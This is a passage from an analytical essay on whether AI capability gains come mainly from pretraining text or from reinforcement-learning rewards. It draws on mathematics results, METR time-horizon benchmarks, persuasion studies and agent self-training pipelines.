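Mathematics is a clearer test of the explanations. A published paper contains a finished proof and usually leaves out the approaches that failed. If models needed records of how proofs were found, they should imitate proofs convincingly but have trouble finding new ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Many mathematicians had presumably tried to solve some of these problems without leaving a public record of their attempts.

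Reinforcement learning rewards explain this result more easily. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The Xena Project, which promotes such proofs, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could check. During reinforcement learning, a model can try many approaches to a problem and learn from those that pass these checks. Its attempts provide a record of the search, so the developer does not need published records of how mathematicians searched.

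One reply in defense of the data explanation is that mathematical text contains more of the problem-solving process than research papers alone suggest. Textbooks work through examples, and people on question-and-answer sites explain why an attempt failed. Ruis and colleagues found that documents explaining a method were influential when models solved simple mathematical problems. But the writer of a worked example usually knows in advance that the approach will succeed, so the example gives little practice in choosing between approaches when nobody knows which one works.

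The other reply is that a proof, like an advertisement, needs only its text to do its job. This makes mathematics easier than robotics for a program that produces text, but the search is still necessary, because a proof can resemble thousands of others and contain a false step.

The October results are therefore evidence against the claim that models need human records of a process to carry it out. They do not show that pretraining text is unimportant, since a model could hardly solve research problems without the definitions, theorems and techniques in finished papers. They also do not show how much each stage of training contributed, and OpenAI could have bought or commissioned records of mathematicians at work.

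### Verifiable and open-ended work

Comparing tasks within one field removes some of the differences between fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. Their project CRUX gives agents long, messy assignments, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

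AI research is a useful test because researchers publish a lot about how they work. Much of the code is public, and some conferences publish reviewers' objections and the authors' replies. If agents mainly needed partial records like these, they should do relatively well at AI research. But the records rarely include a researcher's reasons for choosing one question and abandoning others, so a shortage of data could still be part of the problem.

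METR (2026) found a similar contrast in a single model. In June 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. But on a separate open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Both assignments involved technical work on a computer, so the model probably had broadly similar text to learn from.

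The gap between METR's benchmark and OpenAI's internal work supports the same conclusion. Agents complete about half of METR's tasks that take a person a week, but at OpenAI they reach that rate only on delegated tasks that take a few hours. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to judge the result.

However, that gap also reflects missing context, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. A benchmark task contains everything needed to solve it, while a request from a colleague may depend on last week's meeting. A capable newcomer would also be slower at handling such a request. The contents of that meeting are missing data, but more pretraining on other people's meetings would not supply them.

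It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing than whether it exists. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So judgment is improving too, and no common unit exists for comparing that change in rating with several doublings of a time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

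Either explanation fits the improvement in judgment. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may have taught habits useful elsewhere, or developers may have added better examples of research judgment to the training data.

### Persuasion is hard to check

Persuasion is the main difficulty for the reward explanation. A developer has to ask people, often thousands of them, whether an essay on the minimum wage changed their minds, because a software test can't measure that. If models were simply best at the skills that are easiest to check, persuasion should be one of their weaker skills.

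The reward explanation could rest on user approval, which is much easier to collect. Developers often reward chatbots for answers that people prefer, and a clear, confident answer may also be persuasive. Such rewards could explain some of the differences between finished models, such as the two versions of GPT-4o.

But approval cannot explain how the skill first appeared. The open models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study persuaded people after chat training that did not reward persuasion, so the skill must have come largely from pretraining, as the data explanation predicts.

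METR's philosophy task complicates this success. A model trained on an enormous amount of argument can write arguments that persuade people but still judge philosophical arguments less well than people do. The data explanation fits this result, because web text contains finished arguments far more often than careful comparisons of good and bad ones. The reward explanation also fits, because no program can supply the correct score for a philosophical argument.

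Models learned to persuade before developers had an easy way to measure success, and they learned to find new mathematical proofs without a large public record of how people find them. So neither rewards nor the contents of pretraining text alone can explain both abilities.

### Agent ability since 2025

The time horizon grew roughly twentyfold in less than two years, from o3's 110 minutes to a working week of about 40 hours. The figure is approximate because METR's test suite changed in that period. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since o3 was already past 30 minutes, this difference does not explain the recent growth.

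Web text cannot have changed to the same extent. Developers build corpora from many years of crawls, so the pages from any one year have limited weight. Available counts also show no sign of persuasive text disappearing. Product pages make up a larger share of the recent *FLUX* corpus than of Wettig and colleagues' older one, though different processing could explain this. Nobody appears to have counted action traces on the web year by year, but even if they had become several times more common, they would still be a tiny part of the total.

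Some of the gains came too quickly for changes in the web to explain them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true gain may be smaller, but any gain must have come from Anthropic's training choices.

Progress also accelerated as developers invested more in reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimates that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. The timing supports the reward explanation, but the relationship is not simple. ryan_greenblatt also considered it possible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August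 2025. Progress sped up that year, but without a very large jump.

There is no equally good data series for persuasion. Between August 2024 and March 2025, GPT-4o's effect on political opinions rose by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. This gain is substantial, but there is no natural way to convert it into hours of work. The scale also has a ceiling, since a participant who starts at 90 can move up by only 10 points. Slower growth in persuasion would therefore not prove that persuasion depends on a fixed stock of web text.

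### Did the training data change instead?

The comparison over time does not rule out the data explanation, because training mixtures changed even though the web may have stayed much the same. Developers added midtraining, recordings of people at work and records of agents' own runs. A model from late 2026 may therefore have learned from far more action traces than a model from early 2025.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes how such a change can build on itself. The current model attempts new tasks, and a validation step scores each run 1 or 0. Runs that score 1 join the fine-tuning data, and the rest join the data for the earlier continual pretraining stage. ByteDance then trains the model again on both enlarged datasets, and the improved model produces a higher proportion of good runs. Agent data remains a small part of the continual pretraining mixture but makes up a much larger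 part of the fine-tuning data.

This reply preserves the claim that action traces matter, but makes it depend on the rival explanation. A developer has to sort good runs from bad ones, and the easiest way to do that is with an automatic check. Fields where such checks are easy therefore benefit twice, because developers can reward successful attempts and turn them into new training data. By late 2026, a strong result in software no longer shows whether the rewards or the new data contributed more.

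Some evidence suggests that rewards do more than produce traces. ByteDance's team saw substantial transfer from general-purpose reinforcement learning to agent tasks. If practice on other problems makes a model better at operating a computer, the improvement does not come only from having more computer-use records. However, Singhal and colleagues found evidence that records matter, since including agent runs in midtraining improved the finished agent even when every version had the same fine-tuning.

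Testing models on work that leaves plenty of records but can't be checked automatically would separate the two explanations better. The office archives that AI companies have begun to buy could make such a test possible. A developer could train one model on linked emails, messages and documents from complete projects, and another on the same amount of ordinary business text, without rewarding either for office work. Experienced staff could then judge both models on new assignments, without knowing which model had produced which work. If the first model did clearly better, that would support the data explanation, because automatic rewards could not have produced the difference.
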